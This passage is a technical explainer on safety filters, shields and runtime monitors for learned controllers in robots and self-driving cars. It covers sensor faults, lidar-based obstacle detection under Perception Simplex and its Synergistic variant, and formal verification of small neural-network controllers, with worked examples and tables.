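Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the need for a known model. They use samples to estimate a range for the probability of each outcome, then design the shield for the worst values in that range. Suppose a robot must avoid crashing with 95 percent probability, and each risky move on a wet floor has a small chance of causing a crash. If that chance is known to be 1 percent, the shield can allow five risky moves, since 0.99⁵ = 0.951. If the data show only that it lies between 1 and 3 percent, the shield can allow just one, since two would lower the probability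 of avoiding a crash to 0.97² = 0.941. More data narrow the range and let the robot do more. In their experiments, the controllers earned more reward as the number of samples grew, while the shield kept them safe. The guarantee is statistical, because the true probabilities may lie outside the estimated ranges, and it requires samples from the conditions in which the robot will work.

### Learned controllers behind a fence

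Fences greatly reduce collisions by learned controllers in simulation. In *ShieldNN* (2020), a driving controller trained among obstacles without a fence hit them in 80 percent of episodes at the start of training and 47 percent at the end. A controller trained with a fence had a collision rate near zero.

A controller trained this way may never learn to avoid obstacles, because the filter does it instead. Yang and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They trained four versions and ran them in 1,000 random environments. In some versions, they added a reward term that penalised the controller for proposing commands the filter had to correct.

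| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with no filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the controller that had trained with the filter alone did worse than a controller that had never had one. Nobody would have noticed this with the filter on, because it scored almost the same as the controller trained with both the filter and the reward term. But if the filter dropped out in one run in a hundred, the overall failure rate would be 1.8 percent for the controller trained with the filter alone and 1.1 percent for the one that also had the reward term.

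Even in a simple simulation, about one run in a hundred failed with the filter on. This may be partly because the filter corrects each command only for the nearest obstacle or wall.

A penalty does not always stop a controller from depending on the shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. Without the shield, they still did worse than an agent that had trained unshielded. One difference is that Yang and colleagues' penalty grows with the size of the correction, so the controller can learn how far off it was. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) instead proposes applying the shield less and less often towards the end of training, so that the controller experiences the consequences of its own mistakes.

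The simplest way to handle a controller's dependence on the fence is to leave the fence on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that the dependence does no harm in that case. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller can train behind a filter without any information about it and, in the long run, perform as well as if its training had accounted for the safety limits. There is less research to rely on for a controller that was trained before the fence was added. According to *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026), earlier work had not addressed how to adapt such a controller to a filter already in use.

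Some designers use the filter only during training. Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with the filter and the reward term, then let it walk around obstacles and climb stairs 30 centimetres high without the filter, partly because a filter works badly with noisy estimates of the robot's state. *HULK* (2026) takes the same approach with a humanoid that moves heavy objects, and states that the unfiltered controller does not inherit the filter's guarantee. Engineers therefore have to assess such a robot like any other learned component.

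### When a sensor is wrong

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, measured how much a wrong position harms a fence. They flew a simulated quadrotor towards a goal with an obstacle of radius 0.25 metres in the way, 1,000 times for each filter. At an error level of 0.3, one of the two for which they tabulate results, they found:

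| Filter | Collided | Ran out of time | Computation per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.9% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Standard barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Command must be safe for every possible position | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for drift only | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Worst case for drift, learned | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The standard filter works when errors are small but fails when they are large. At an error level of 0.1, only 0.1 percent of flights collided.

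With the filter in the third row, the drone can hesitate in front of an obstacle that may be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, because no single turn is safe in both cases. Rober and colleagues' own filter, in the fourth row, avoids this by splitting the barrier condition in two. It uses the worst possible position to calculate how the safety margin changes by itself, but the measured position to choose which way to steer. A quick calculation afterwards can often confirm that the chosen command is safe for every possible position, but the guarantee does not apply when the calculation cannot confirm this.

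In the last row, the fence itself includes a learned component, a neural network that estimates the worst case instead of searching for it. This version was fast and had no collisions, but it has no formal guarantee, and the network may set too small a margin on inputs unlike its training data.

Rober and colleagues also tested the learned version on a four-legged robot that underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18 percent, and they added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot collided in three of ten trials with the standard filter and in none of ten with the learned one, although ten trials without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 26 percent. Both error-aware filters also need a bound on the error, and no margin can cover a detector that misses the overturned trailer and so reports no distance at all.

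A broken sensor is a different problem, because its error may have no useful bound. Classical fault-tolerant control first finds the faulty sensor and then reconfigures. Zhang (2025), in *Resilient Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, avoids waiting for the diagnosis. Engineers list the possible faults in advance, along with the sensors each would affect. For each fault, the system keeps a separate state estimate that ignores those sensors and a separate barrier condition based on that estimate. A command must satisfy all the conditions.

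A simplified version with the wall shows why this works. Three sensors measure the distance, and the third is stuck at 9 metres while the other two correctly read 4. Averaging each pair gives:

| Sensor ignored | Estimated distance | Speed limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6.5 m | 3.25 m/s |
| Second | 6.5 m | 3.25 m/s |
| Third | 4 m | 2 m/s |

The lowest limit is the correct one, and the robot obeys it without knowing which sensor has failed.

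When there are obstacles on several sides, the conditions can conflict because one estimate may require a left turn and another a right turn. The system then compares both estimates with a third that ignores both sets of suspect sensors, and discards any that differs from it by more than a set threshold. If conditions still conflict, the system discards more estimates, starting with those that fit their own sensor readings worst, until a command can satisfy the remaining conditions.

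Zhang compared this with the conventional method, which detects a fault and then reconfigures. The comparison used a single simulated scenario, in which a wheeled robot received false data from one position sensor. The conventional method identified the faulty sensor correctly but reacted too slowly to keep the robot out of the unsafe region. With the fault-tolerant conditions, the robot stayed safe and reached its goal.

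Zhang's safety theorem covers only the faults on the list, one at a time, and the system must be able to estimate its state without the sensors affected by any two of those faults. The proved probability of staying safe also falls with time, because it contains the factor e^(−ζT), where T is the duration and ζ is the largest value of h in the safe region. With ζ = 1, it is below 0.005 percent after ten seconds. This is only a lower bound, so the real risk may be far smaller than it suggests.

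### When an actuator is wrong

An actuator fault can make the robot move differently from the command the fence approved. Suppose the robot near the wall drives up to δ faster than commanded. The fence can keep a reserve r by allowing only u ≤ αd − r. If δ is no larger than r, the robot still stays clear of the wall. If δ is larger, the robot can pass the boundary by up to (δ − r)/α. With α = 0.5, r = 0.2 m/s and δ = 0.5 m/s, that is 0.6 metres, so engineers should draw the boundary at least that far in front of the wall. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves for a general class of barrier functions that the original safe region remains intact when actuator errors are small, but that only an enlarged region can be guaranteed when they are larger.

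A reserve does not help much when a motor fails. The fence then has to work with the remaining actuators, and published methods tend to assume that the fault has already been diagnosed. *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) keeps a plant safe while an attacker controls some of its inputs, provided that designers know which inputs are vulnerable. *Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing under Single-Motor Loss of Effectiveness* (2026) presents a supervisor for landing a drone with a weakened motor, but gives the supervisor the motor's identity and remaining thrust. Rajabinezhad and Zuo (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Attack-Resilient CLF-CBF Quadratic Programs*, need a limit on how fast false commands grow, but not on their size. Their fence lets the plant leave the safe region for a while before bringing it back,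 which does not help if leaving the region means hitting a wall. Their evidence is only numerical.

### A wrong model, or no permitted command

A fence predicts the effect of each command from a model of the plant, so an error in the model can let an unsafe command through. Suppose the example car, whose fence assumes braking of 6 m/s², is on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s². If the obstacle comes into view at 40 metres, the car still stops in time, because the fence never requires more than about 3.6 m/s². If it comes into view at 25 metres, h is 6.25, which counts as safe, but the car needs 28 metres to stop on this road and hits the obstacle at 5 m/s.

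Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, analysed what happens to the safety guarantee when the equations of motion are somewhat wrong. Layered designs add another assumption. Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, prove that their filter keeps legged robots safe if the robot's lower-level controller follows the filtered velocity commands accurately. The F-16's measured overshoots show how far a real machine can depart from its model, but they are of little use for predicting how far another aircraft will.

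Adhikary and Dey note that finding a suitable h is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Some designers therefore train a neural network to represent h, but the network then needs its own proof.

Sometimes no command satisfies every limit. A robot one metre from a wall may go no faster than 0.5 m/s, while a cart coming up behind it may require at least 0.8 m/s. Weak actuators can cause the same conflict. The car's barrier function avoids it for a single obstacle, because full braking always satisfies the condition while h is positive. The F-16's fence works the same way, using the level turn instead of braking. For linear plants with straight-edged safe regions, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, give tests that engineers can run in advance to find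 where a permitted command exists. Their answer is mathematical, and they illustrate it with an aircraft example.

In practice, many filters allow a violation at a price. They add a slack s to the limit and minimise

(u − u_learned)² + ws²

where w is a large weight. The optimisation then always has a solution, but *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that some slack generally remains, however large the weight. For the robot that asks for 3 m/s where the limit is 2, a weight of 99 gives 2.01 m/s. An excess of one centimetre per second is harmless four metres from a wall. But the same formula also returns a command when the robot is trapped between the wall and the cart, and that command is a compromise between two limits, both of which it breaks.

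## What happens when the safety layer also depends on perception?

The fallbacks and fences described so far all work from the state of the plant. Ordinary instruments can measure the angles of a pendulum or the altitude of an F-16, but a car on an open road also needs information about what lies ahead, which usually comes from a learned detector. If the detector misses the overturned trailer, neither the fallback nor the fence intervenes, even though both work as designed.

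A safety layer that depends on perception needs its own check, so the regress returns in the part of the system that engineers trust to enforce safety whatever the learned part does. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns that one sensing failure can invalidate both the check that permits an action and the fallback behind it.

Better software behind the same detector cannot solve this. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit for any gate, meaning any component that permits or blocks a learned controller's actions. Take two situations, one with a clear road and one with a trailer ahead. Let β be the chance that the gate blocks driving on when the road is clear, and α the chance that it permits an unsafe action when the trailer is there. Let δ measure how well the gate's observations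 distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the gate receives only the detector's output, and the detector reports "clear road" with or without a trailer in the way, then δ, which measures how well the gate's input distinguishes the two situations, is 0. A gate that blocks driving on a clear road 1 percent of the time must then permit driving into the trailer at least 99 percent of the time. If a second sensor raises δ to 0.95, that minimum falls to 4 percent. Alternatively, the gate can permit only actions that are safe in both situations, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the range of a reliable sensor.

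Another approach is to correct the learned state estimate. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) trained a second network to estimate which true states could have produced each perception output. The controller acts on the most dangerous of these states. In simulated cruise control, this made 33 of 45 previously unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened the corrected runs by only 2.8 percent on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to errors in the estimated range of states. The corrector is also learned, so it also needs evidence that it is reliable.

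### An obstacle detector without learning

A safety layer needs to perceive much less than a driver does. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reduces the task to finding how far away an obstacle is and which line on the road the car must not cross. The layer does not need to identify obstacles, because the car has to avoid all of them. It can ignore anything completely hidden behind a wall, because a car that avoids the wall avoids that too. It may underestimate a distance, which only makes the car more cautious, but any overestimate must stay within a known bound.

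Leaving out classification also removes a source of error. Bansal and colleagues list four fatal crashes of partly or fully automated cars with public investigation reports. In three, the software did not detect a truck, a white semi-trailer or a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a barrier). In the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian because its classification of the person kept changing. All four lapses concern whether something was there at all, though they may not have caused the crashes.

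The obstacle detector is Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that uses only the geometry of lidar measurements. Suppose a lidar sits two metres above a flat road, and three neighbouring beams would reach the ground at 20, 22 and 24.4 metres. A box at least 28 centimetres tall stands at 21 metres. The first beam hits the road in front of the box, the second hits the box 9 centimetres up, and the third hits it 28 centimetres up.

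The algorithm calculates the slope between each point and the next, and marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. The slope from the road to the first point on a box is only 5 degrees, so a box 20 centimetres tall would pass as road. The slope between two points on the box is 90 degrees, so the algorithm is certain to detect a box that is at least 28 centimetres tall.

The beams spread out with distance, so the height needed for certain detection grows. It grows in small jumps, and Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above them. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

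y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. For a 64-beam lidar on a Waymo car, the required height before this rounding up stayed below half a metre out to 75 metres.

### From a height to a speed limit

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, turn this bound into a maximum speed. Regulators would first have to set the lowest obstacle that a car must detect. The bound gives the distance at which detection is certain, and subtracting a safety margin leaves a distance D in which to stop. With braking a and a total delay L, the maximum safe speed is

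v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For the example car, a is 6 m/s² and L is 0.3 seconds, made up of 0.2 for the brakes and 0.1 between checks. With illustrative values of k = 0.03 and b = 0.12 metres, and no safety margin, the limits are:

| Lowest obstacle that the car must detect | Distance at which detection is certain | Maximum safe speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 m, the rear of a car | 21 m | 14.2 m/s |
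| 0.42 m | 10 m | 9.3 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 6 m | 6.9 m/s |

The algorithm would detect an overturned trailer 2.5 metres high from 79 metres away, but the car still cannot drive faster, because the next obstacle may be low.

While the car drives, the safety layer compares the obstacles it detects by lidar with those the learned layer reports. It brakes if the learned layer has missed an obstacle that the car could collide with before stopping. Otherwise, the learned layer keeps control.

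Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2,400 simulated approaches to a stationary car. With braking of 7.5 m/s² and a lidar with only 32 beams, the formula gave a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That limit corresponds to the lidar being certain to detect the car at about 21 metres, although its range was 100 metres. Below the limit, a vehicle whose learned layer missed the obstacle did as well as one that braked from the start, but above it, the first vehicle had more collisions.

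The 17.71 m/s limit is based on a delay of 0.01 seconds, but the safety layer's slowest measured steps add up to 0.048 seconds. With that delay, the limit falls to 17.4 m/s. The difference is small, but a guarantee has to use the longest delay that can occur.

Bansal and colleagues also ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recordings. After they removed objects that were too close for the roof lidar or posed no risk of collision, 7,565 labelled objects remained. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them and left 163 apparent misses. They inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes, so they counted no real misses. This is encouraging, but the same objects recur from frame to frame, so 7,565 labels are much weaker evidence than 7,565 separate encounters.

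### What the guarantee leaves uncovered

The safety layer cannot distinguish a concrete block from an empty cardboard box, so it brakes for both. It also cannot detect a red light or a misread speed limit. It withdraws its override once the learned layer detects the obstacle, so the guarantee covers missed obstacles but not bad decisions about detected ones. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the learned layer detects the deer and drives on, the safety layer does not intervene, because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle and the safety layer cannot determine which is worse.

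It also covers only obstacles that stand still or move away. From 15 m/s, the example car needs 2.8 seconds and 23.25 metres to stop, including the 0.3-second delay. A vehicle approaching at the same speed travels 42 metres in that time, so the car would have to detect it from 65 metres away to stop before they meet. Even then, the other vehicle could still hit the stopped car.

The proof also assumes that every lidar beam hitting a solid surface within range returns a usable signal. This assumption can fail on very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. *Perception Simplex* gives a rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. A 100-metre lidar would then reach one metre in dense fog, and the example car's speed limit would be about 2 m/s. To apply that limit, the car needs an estimate of its lidar's current range, which Bansal and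 colleagues leave to other methods.

The proof also covers only the software step that separates obstacles from road. It does not cover the later steps that group points into objects and remove false detections, so a fault in those steps could discard an obstacle that the first step had found.

### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

Perception Simplex can be too cautious to be useful because its lidar detector has no information about lanes. If the learned layer misses a car parked in the next lane, the safety layer may stop for it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) reduces such stops by letting the two layers exchange information.

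The safety layer can send the obstacle's position to the learned layer and request a new action before overriding it. The car carries out the new action if it passes the safety check and brakes if it doesn't. Allowing repeated attempts can make some checks less reliable. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a statistical test has a 5 percent chance of passing each unsafe action and its errors are independent, at least one of ten unsafe proposals gets through 40 percent of the time. Synergistic Simplex avoids this problem by assuming that its check never passes an unsafe action, but for a car that assumption holds only if the obstacle positions are correct.

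The safety layer receives the learned layer's estimate of where the lanes are and uses it to decide how to respond to obstacles. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. Safety engineers normally forbid such a link because an error in the learned layer could then disable the protection against such errors.

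To decide which learned outputs the safety layer may use, Bansal and colleagues draw the driving software as a dependency graph. Each function is a node, and an arrow from one function to another means that a fault in the first can spread to the second. They assume that the arrows never form a loop. Every learned function then falls into one of three groups, according to its position relative to the learned obstacle detector:

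- An independent function has no directed path to or from the obstacle detector, meaning no route that follows the arrows. The safety layer may use its output. Lane detection is their example.
- An upstream function feeds the obstacle detector, as image preparation does. The safety layer may not use its output.
- A downstream function depends on the obstacle detector, as a path planner does. Feeding its output back could create a loop, which the analysis does not cover, so they leave this case for later work.

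The ban on upstream functions follows from a short proof. In Perception Simplex, a fault in image preparation can make the learned detector miss the trailer, but the lidar detector still detects it because it does not use the prepared images. If it did, the same fault could make both detectors miss the trailer. Suppose the fault corrupts the safety layer with probability 0.5, and a missed obstacle then leads to an unsafe command with probability 0.9. The probability of an unsafe command rises from zero to 0.45.

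Perception Simplex's collision check may already depend indirectly on the obstacle detector. The check predicts the car's position along the locally planned path, and in an ordinary driving system the planner depends on the detector. The 2026 analysis does not cover this dependence.

### The failure probabilities

For an independent function, the analysis uses three probabilities:

- f₁ is the chance that a lane-detection fault leads to an unsafe command by itself.
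- f₂ is the chance that a missed obstacle does so when no safety layer catches it.
- f₃ is the chance that a lane-detection fault corrupts the safety layer.

With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, chosen for illustration, the probabilities of an unsafe command are:

| What is faulty | Learned layer alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane detector only | f₁ = 0.20 | f₁ = 0.20 | f₁ = 0.20 |
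| Obstacle detector only | f₂ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ = 0.92 | f₁ = 0.20 | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ = 0.56 |

The main theorem shows that Synergistic Simplex is as safe as Perception Simplex when only the obstacle detector is faulty (the second row). Another theorem shows that, in the third row, Synergistic Simplex is never safer than Perception Simplex and never less safe than the learned layer alone. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, though with these numbers the risk in that row nearly triples. They place the added risk outside the guarantee because Perception Simplex does not guarantee safety when the lane detector is faulty either.

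### Tests in CARLA and nuPlan

For the learned layer, Bansal and colleagues used TransFuser++, a network that drives a simulated car in CARLA from camera and lidar data. They recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so that the car drove as if it had missed the obstacle. Each design had ten runs with the obstacle in the car's own lane and ten with it in the next lane:

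| Design | Own lane: collisions | Own lane: routes completed | Next lane: collisions | Next lane: routes completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned layer alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

With the obstacle in the next lane, completed routes took an average of 10.5 seconds for the learned layer alone and about 15 seconds for the other two. The increase from one completed route to seven is unlikely to be due to chance.

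TransFuser++ cannot accept external constraints, so the other link was tested separately, with a different planner in the simulator nuPlan. When the safety layer reported the missed obstacle, the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes. Nobody has yet tested both links in one car.

Lane information prevented needless stops in the CARLA runs, but Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lane detection throughout, so the runs do not show that relying on it is safe. Replaying commands also simulates an obstacle-detection error without disturbing the network that estimates the lanes, whereas a real error might affect both obstacle detection and lane estimates.

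### Two outputs of one network

In TransFuser++, the same network produces the lane map and the vehicle detections. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes an encoder that turns camera and lidar data into internal features, which several decoders then use. One decoder draws a map of the road and its lane markings as seen from above, and another marks vehicles.

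Neither the obstacle detector's output nor the lane map feeds the other, so no directed path joins them and they count as independent. But if the encoder gets its own node in the graph, with an arrow to each decoder, it is upstream of the obstacle detector, and the safety layer is not allowed to use its features directly. The safety layer is still allowed to use the lane map, which the network computes from those same features. A fault in the encoder can therefore reach the safety layer through the lane map, the kind of route the upstream theorem was meant to block.

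The theorem about independent functions remains true because it covers only cases in which the lane detector has no fault. An encoder fault that corrupts both outputs falls in the third row of the probability table, outside the guarantee. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on how often that case occurs.

Suppose each detector is faulty in one situation in 1,000. With the values above, Perception Simplex fails with probability 0.001 × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁴. Synergistic Simplex adds f₂f₃(1 − f₁) = 0.36 times the probability that both are faulty:

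- If the faults coincide only by chance, both are faulty once in a million situations, and the total risk rises by 0.2 percent.
- If a tenth of the obstacle detector's faults also affect the lane map, both are faulty once in 10,000 situations, and the total risk rises by 18 percent.

Synergistic Simplex would still be more than four times safer than the learned layer alone. But how much safety is lost depends on the joint failure rate, which the graph does not include and nobody has published for TransFuser++.

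The available evidence is indirect. *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that in a driving network with a shared encoder, an attack on one task also affected the others, though deliberate attacks may not resemble natural errors. Outputs that share an encoder can also fail separately. Jaeger and colleagues show that an earlier version of the network drew an accurate road map while planning a path into the opposing lane.

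Separate networks would remove the shared encoder but not every shared cause of error. Miao and colleagues used one network for vehicles and another for lanes, and rain and fog could increase errors in both. In the CARLA tests, the learned layer and the safety layer both use lidar, and the analysis assumes no sensor fails.

Automotive safety engineers already have terms for this distinction. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, which summarises terms from a road-vehicle safety standard, defines a cascading failure as one element's failure causing another to fail, and a common-cause failure as several elements failing from one root cause. Haworth (2017) points out in *A question about ISO26262* that the standard's "freedom from interference" means only the absence of cascading failures, which is roughly what "no directed path" establishes. According to *Independence and Non-interference* (2009),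 a function and its safety mechanism must meet the stronger requirement of full independence.

A stricter rule would exclude any output that shares an upstream function with the obstacle detector. It would rule out TransFuser++'s lane map and probably many other outputs, since driving perception is often a single network with several outputs, according to *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022). Engineers could instead allow the shared function and measure how often missed obstacles and lane errors occur together. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers state their independence assumptions explicitly and test safety mechanisms with degraded information.

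### Is lane detection like a working brake?

Bansal and colleagues defend their assumption of correct lane detection by comparing it to Perception Simplex's assumption that the brakes work. No one considers the assumption about brakes a flaw, because a car with failed brakes is unsafe anyway, and in their view the same is true of a car that cannot find its lane.

Every safety argument assumes that something works, and a car that drifts into oncoming traffic is in danger whatever its safety layer does. But it is harder to justify relying on lane detection than on brakes. Engineers can fit a second brake circuit and measure the pressure to detect a fault, and brakes have a written specification, which lane detection lacks. Bansal and colleagues call lane detection a comparatively mature task, yet *SnowyLane* (2025) reports that two commonly used lane datasets lack adverse weather, and that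 two others include some rain and falling snow but no snow-covered roads. Low sun can also affect both lane detection and obstacle detection, whereas a corroded brake line has no effect on whether a network recognises a trailer.

A small lane error may not endanger the car by itself, although the comparison also assumes that it does. Suppose the trailer's rear end juts 40 centimetres into the car's lane, and the lane map places the lane's edge on that side 50 centimetres too far in. The car may still steer well enough, but its safety layer assigns the trailer to the next lane and only releases the throttle. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s, 21 metres from the trailer, and slows at 0.5 m/s², it hits the trailer at 14.3 m/s.

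In TransFuser++, even a large error in the lane map may not affect the steering. The map is an auxiliary output that helps the encoder learn useful features during training, and a separate decoder plans the path. If a faulty map has no effect on driving, f₁ is zero. In that case, when both detectors are faulty, Perception Simplex is safe, but Synergistic Simplex fails with probability f₂f₃ = 0.45. The new link therefore adds a way to fail, although Bansal and colleagues maintain that it adds none.

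Wan and colleagues propose that a safety layer can use unverified information without risk if the information can only reduce the set of permitted actions. Lane information would meet this condition if it could only make the car brake more often. In Synergistic Simplex, however, it cancels braking that the lidar detector would have triggered, so the safety argument depends on the lane information being correct.

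But needless braking can cause rear-end collisions. The CARLA tests had no other traffic, so they cannot show whether the link prevents more collisions than it causes.

### Simpler and different sensors

Engineers could also get the missing context without a learned lane detector. Ordinary code can use the steering angle to predict the strip of road the car will cover, and brake only for obstacles in that strip or within a set margin of it. For a car 1.8 metres wide with a margin of half a metre on each side, the checked area is 2.8 metres wide, which fits within a typical lane. On a straight road, this would prevent many of the needless stops without using any learned output.

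The strip works less well before a bend. Over a distance x, a road that curves with radius R shifts sideways by about x²/(2R). For a radius of 100 metres, the shift is 2.2 metres at a distance of 21 metres. While the car is still driving straight, an obstacle in its own lane could therefore lie outside the strip, and the car might not brake until it had started to turn. Widening the strip by 2.2 metres on each side would cover the bend but bring back most of the needless stops.

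A stored map and satellite positioning could supply the shape of the road. TransFuser++ already relies on map points in the centre of the lane, and Jaeger and colleagues warn that positioning as accurate as CARLA's may not be available on real roads. A positioning error of two metres could put an obstacle in the wrong lane, just as a faulty lane map could. But the usual causes of such an error, such as an outdated map or tall buildings that block satellite signals, have little to do with how a trailer looks to a camera.

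*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the lidar method to an air taxi. The safety layer checks whether something is standing on the landing target by comparing the measured distance with the expected one, which it calculates from the positions of the aircraft and the target. This again exchanges one dependence for another, since the check needs the aircraft's position instead of a trained network.

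Several simple sensors could cover more situations than one sensor can. Bansal and colleagues plan to extend the guarantee in *Perception Simplex* by combining different sensor types, each with an algorithm that engineers can analyse. Radar could help in fog, where lidar loses most of its range. Each new sensor would need its own version of the height-and-distance bound, stating which obstacles the sensor can miss. The car's speed limit would then have to depend on which guarantee still holds in the current weather.

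## Can a learned monitor or controller be proved correct?

The regress of learned components checking one another ends if the last checker is a verification program instead of another trained component. This is ordinary software that takes a network's weights and a precise statement about the network's behaviour, then proves the statement, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. A proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody thought to test. Engineers must still trust the program and be able to write the statement.

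### Bounds on a tiny network

Suppose a learned controller keeps a car in its lane. Its input x is the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, between −1 and 1. It has two internal units, each of which outputs zero when its sum is negative:

h₁ = max(0, 2x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

The output is the steering angle to the left, in degrees:

y = h₁ − h₂ − 1

The controller must never steer by more than 1.1 degrees in either direction. Testing a million values of x would leave the values between them unchecked, so a verifier computes bounds on the output for the whole range of x at once. The sum 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, so h₁ lies between 0 and 3. Similarly, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 and 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that the controller stays within 1.1 degrees. The upper bound combines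 h₁ = 3 with h₂ = 0, but h₁ reaches 3 only at x = 1, where h₂ is 1.

Linear bounds do better because they keep x in the calculation. Over this range, h₁ is never above the line 1.5x + 1.5, and h₂ is never below the line 0.75(2x − 1). So

y ≤ (1.5x + 1.5) − 0.75(2x − 1) − 1 = 1.25

and similar lines show that y is at least −1.25. The slope of 0.75 in the second line is a free choice. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, and the verifier searches for the one that gives the tightest.

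The bound is still above 1.1, so the verifier splits the problem at x = 0.5, where the second unit switches on. Below 0.5, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 2, so y lies between −1 and 1. Above 0.5, both units are on and y = (2x + 1) − (2x − 1) − 1 = 1. Both halves meet the requirement, which completes the proof. This method is called branch-and-bound.

If n of a network's units may be either on or off, a verifier may have to check up to 2ⁿ cases. Good verifiers split only where the bounds are too loose, and use graphics processors to bound many cases at once. Even so, the National Academies committee cites this exponential growth as one reason medium-sized networks are hard to verify.

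### Adding the plant

Lane-keeping depends on both the steering angle and how the car responds, so a limit on the angle alone does not show that the car will stay in its lane. For closed-loop verification, engineers combine the network with a model of the plant and compute every state the combined system could reach over many control steps.

Suppose each degree of steering moves the car half a metre sideways per step, so that a car at position x steered by y degrees moves to x − 0.5y. The car starts between 0.5 and 1 metre right of centre. The controller steers by one degree, which brings the car to between 0 and 0.5 metres. In that range the controller steers by 2x degrees, so the next step takes the car exactly to the centre, where it stays.

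A verifier that bounds the network and the car separately misses this. After the first step, it bounds x between 0 and 0.5 and y between 0 and 1 but doesn't track how they are related, so it allows any next position from −0.5 to 0.5. Two steps later its range is −1.5 to 1.5, so it cannot rule out that the car has left the lane, although the real car is on the centre line.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that puts linear bounds on the plant's nonlinear equations as well as on the network, so that one calculation can cover both over all the time steps. If the result is too loose, CLIPPER splits either a unit in the network or the range of states at some step.

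They tried it on twelve standard problems from a 2025 competition. In four of these the requirement turned out to be false. CLIPPER proved six of the remaining eight:

| Problem | Numbers describing the plant's state | Control steps | Time to prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s |
| TORA 1, an oscillating mass | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s |
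| Unicycle, a wheeled vehicle | 4 | 50 | 79 s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 106 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof |

None of the five rival tools proved the last two either. Docking has only four state variables, so size is not the only obstacle. CLIPPER describes the reachable states as boxes, which fit badly when the set of states rotates as a vehicle turns. CORA, an older tool that uses more flexible shapes, was faster on the wheeled vehicle and both navigation problems.

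These proofs apply to simplified plants. Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with discrete steps, so the proofs do not cover what happens between steps. The controllers also receive the plant's state directly, whereas a car has to estimate much of its state from images.

### How large a network can be

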